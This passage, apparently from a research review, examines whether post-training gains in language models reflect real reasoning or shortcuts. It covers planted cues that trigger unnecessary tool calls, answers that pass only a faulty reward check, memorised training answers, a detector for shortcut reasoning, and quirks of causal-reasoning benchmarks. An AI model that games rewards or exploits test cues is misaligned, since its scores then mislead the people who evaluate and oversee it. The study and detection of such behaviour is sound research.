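Lucky guesses probably don't explain these gains. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 224 attempts could produce some right answers by chance. But chance would favour the base models, whose answers varied more. Qwen3-4B's base version gave an average of 26 different answers in 48 attempts at a problem, compared with about two for the released version. Memorization is also unlikely to explain all the gains, because half of the AIME problems date from 2026, after Qwen3's release.

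However, both trained versions in the table learned by distillation, so their gains may come from methods copied from a stronger model. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the only model in the study trained with GRPO, did not solve more problems with many attempts than a distilled version of the same base model. Its developer used different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The study is good evidence that post-training can extend what a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning does so.

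The distilled models also seemed less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at each of three paraphrases of a problem. Of the problems that the base Qwen3-4B model solved in at least one paraphrase, it failed 51% in another. That share was 23% for the distilled model and 6% for the released version.

Higher accuracy alone could produce much of this fall. Suppose that paraphrasing has no effect and every attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of solving a given paraphrase at least once is then s = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, and the share of solved problems that the model fails in another paraphrase is

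1 − s³ / (1 − (1 − s)³).

This share is 81% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 20%. A model could therefore appear much less sensitive to paraphrasing just because it solved more problems.

### Shortcuts learned during training

Reinforcement learning can also create a shortcut that the starting model did not have. For example, Yang and colleagues put a web-index tag on factual questions, and the tag later raised their agent's rate of search calls on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points.

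They also ran the reverse experiment, adding programming cues in training to the maths problems, for which a Python interpreter was the useful tool. At test time, they added the same cues to factual questions. A header from a programming notebook changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3 points, and a tag reading "CODE" changed it by +0.7. A third cue raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

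This asymmetry probably arose because the agent learned the factual task but not the maths task. During 30 training steps, its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at about 45–50% on maths. If searching leads to right answers on questions with a tag, the agent can learn to search whenever it sees the tag, but there is nothing to reinforce a link between a tag and Python if using Python brings no extra reward.

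The meaning of the cue mattered too. When Yang and colleagues moved the programming cues to the factual questions, the agent learned the task, but the cues later raised the rate of unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. So for a strong shortcut to form, the agent had to learn the task and the cue had to suggest the tool. These conclusions come from only two kinds of task, with one training run for each condition.

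Another cue was an instruction to put the final answer inside special tags. When this cue always accompanied questions that called for search, it raised unnecessary searches on a harder set of maths problems by 21.7 points. The increase fell to 11.7 points when the cue accompanied such questions 80% of the time, and the shortcut disappeared at 70%.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a language model judged unnecessary reduced the effect of all three search cues to almost zero. The reported results for this penalty cover only maths problems, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

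#### Full reward with unsupported steps

A model can also earn full reward without a planted cue. Rahman and colleagues trained models with GRPO on only eight maths problems and recorded when the training reward stopped rising. The table shows how much the models' test accuracy had improved by then.

| Model | Step at which reward levelled off | Gain on Math500 | Gain on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
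| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Rahman and colleagues then used a language model to check whether the written steps in correct responses supported the answers. On maths, the steps did so much less often in Llama's responses than in those of the Qwen models. They conclude that Llama had memorized many of the training answers instead of learning how to reach them. But Llama had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B was a base model, so some of its larger gain may have come from learning the expected format.

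The explanation also fits less well outside maths. When trained on science questions, all the models usually gave steps that supported their answers, yet Llama's reward still levelled off early. On graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen had similar shares of supported answers. The variety of the models' well-supported solutions did distinguish them in all three subjects.

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama model on 43,500 maths problems before reinforcement learning, using either full written reasoning or only final solutions. Full reasoning, unlike final solutions alone, led to substantial gains when the later reinforcement learning used just eight problems or rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It also increased the share of answers that the model's reasoning steps supported.

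Both versions used the same questions, but the one with reasoning contained almost four times as much text. The researchers also measured ordinary accuracy rather than the reliance gap.

#### Removing the hint

Zhang and colleagues' hint-removal test can expose a shortcut even when the written steps look sound. When the flaw is in the reward instead of the question, they rescore the model's answer with a correct check and count the response as shortcut reasoning if the answer passes only the faulty check. In the hint test, comparing a single answer given with the hint to a single answer given without it can mislabel a response by chance, so repeated sampling would help here too.

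Shortcut responses tend to settle on an answer early, and the researchers also used this to build a detector that needs only a single response. After each reasoning step, the detector measures how spread out the model's probabilities would be if the model had to answer at that point. It requires neither the correct answer nor knowledge of the cue.

The table compares this detector with GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning, on responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The F1 score rises when a method catches more shortcuts and falls when it raises more false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

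| Source of the shortcut | GPT-4o, maths | Early confidence, maths | GPT-4o, code | Early confidence, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint from a professor | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Answer placed in the question without comment | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Faulty reward check | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Early confidence did better in five of the six cases. It doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because a model may also settle early when a question is easy. It could still help researchers examine the questions that a model answers correctly only after reasoning training. If the model settles on those answers unusually early, a sensible next step would be to remove possible cues from the questions.

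### Fitting the question generator

Post-training can produce very large gains on a narrow set of tasks. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model to calculate causal effects. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with several methods, including GRPO, and tested it on the CaLM benchmark.

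| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on CaLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 27.2% |
| Same model after supervised fine-tuning | 14 billion | 70.2% |
| Same model after GRPO | 14 billion | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 billion | 57.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Not published | 55.4% |

The 14-billion-parameter model beat one almost 48 times its size, but only the smaller model had trained on 3,500 questions made by the same method as the test questions. The smaller model's average score on ordinary maths problems barely changed, from 72.7% before training to 72.9% after GRPO. The gain was therefore specific to causal questions, or perhaps to this way of writing them.

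An example from Chen and colleagues suggests that the model may have learned some of the generator's conventions. In an invented world, appearance has a 43.58% chance of being high when traffic congestion is low and a 5.11% chance when congestion is high. The question is whether, for those with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The natural answer is no, but the official answer is yes, with an effect of 0.3847. The generator subtracted the high-congestion probability from the low-congestion one, while the wording suggests the opposite order.

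A model trained on such questions can learn the convention, while a model without that training may get no credit even when it reasons correctly. On this type of question, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22%, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model scored 90%. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it makes the comparison with larger models less convincing.

#### Irrelevant conditions at three sizes

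Chen and colleagues also tested whether training helped models handle distractors by adding two true but useless conditions to each question. They trained models at three sizes, so this is one of the few experiments that vary both size and reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on the original questions, then with the added conditions.

| Size | Supervised fine-tuning | Gap | GRPO | Gap |
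|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 49.3% → 45.8% | 3.5 points | 58.5% → 48.7% | 9.8 points |
| 14 billion | 70.2% → 66.3% | 3.9 points | 93.5% → 92.0% | 1.5 points |
| 32 billion | 72.7% → 68.7% | 4.0 points | 91.6% → 87.3% | 4.3 points |

GRPO produced much higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning at every size, but it didn't consistently reduce the gap. The gap was wider with GRPO at 7 billion parameters, narrower at 14 billion and about the same at 32 billion. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was almost the same at every size. All of these models had already learned to reason by distillation, so the table compares two kinds of further training, not models with and without reasoning training.

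Other tests support the claim that GRPO taught more than one simple cue. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction naming the kind of effect to calculate, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points for models trained with online reinforcement learning (GRPO or a related method, PPO), but by 30.7 points for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. But all of their causal test sets came from CaLM questions, so a pattern common to that source could help a model on all of them.

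#### Patterns in a similar generator

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports such patterns in CLadder, the set of causal problems that Gui and Ji also used. Many of its questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment increases it. Comparing those two numbers almost always gives the right answer, even when a question includes a complicated causal graph and several other probabilities.

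The researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as question length, certain phrases and the first few probabilities. It reached 87% accuracy with no representation of the causal graph. They also fine-tuned four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from between 52% and 64% to above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000.

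Removing information that the calculation should require had surprisingly little effect on frontier models. Without the causal graph and background conditions, the accuracy of five models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This alone is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model could assume a simple graph and usually be right. The models also stayed 11 to 21 points above chance when Clarke and colleagues removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, which is harder to explain.

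Models that did well on CLadder failed on CounterBench, an independent test of counterfactual reasoning. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on CLadder and 50.3% on CounterBench, where guessing would give 50%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely scored high on CLadder because they had learned its patterns from published examples.

Some of their results don't fit that explanation well. Language models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder examples scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench, and the random forest scored 79%, so the two tests share some useful patterns. If the frontier models had learned the same patterns, they should have done better than chance on CounterBench. They also missed an easy pattern in CLadder's questions about collider bias, where the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning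 scored 69.7%.

Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy on CLadder from 76.3% to 91.7%. Some of that gain may come from the model calculating correctly, even if it also uses shortcuts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that CLadder can't establish that a model reasons causally than that frontier models use one particular shortcut.

Clarke and colleagues tested CLadder, not CaLM, so their findings apply to the 14-billion-parameter model only by analogy. CaLM asks for an exact number as well as a yes or no, so simply comparing two probabilities is less useful. But a model could still learn which formula goes with which form of question. Testing the model on causal questions written by another group, with clearly stated conventions, would help show whether it had learned these pairings or a more general ability.

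### Which explanations also apply to scale

The concern about memorization applies at least as much to gains from scale, because larger models remember more of their training text. Newer large models may also have seen more test material. CLadder accuracy rose from 55.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 84.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning, but CLadder's questions became public during that period. Comparing models of different sizes within one family makes their exposure to test material more equal, but the larger model may still memorize more from the same text.

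Elicitation may explain part of the gain from scale, since a larger model may respond better to a particular prompt without being better at the task. Li and colleagues' results suggest that scale also adds ability. With 224 attempts at each AIME problem, Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model solved 55%, and the 4-billion-parameter one solved 47%. Distillation raised the smaller model's result by 30 points, far more than doubling its size did. A fair comparison of short answers would give each base model the opening that works best for it.

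Increasing model size can make a model better at finding a faulty reward or noticing a subtle cue in its training data, although it doesn't introduce the faulty reward itself. Yang and colleagues found that a shortcut formed only where the agent had also learned the task. If that holds more generally, a larger model could be more vulnerable to shortcuts on tasks that a smaller one can't learn.

Task-specific fitting is less of a problem when models of different sizes have the same training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four models of different sizes, and all four improved at about the same rate, so the number of CLadder examples mattered more than the number of parameters. Fitting is a much greater problem when researchers train a small model on a test's question format and compare it with a larger model that wasn't trained on that format.
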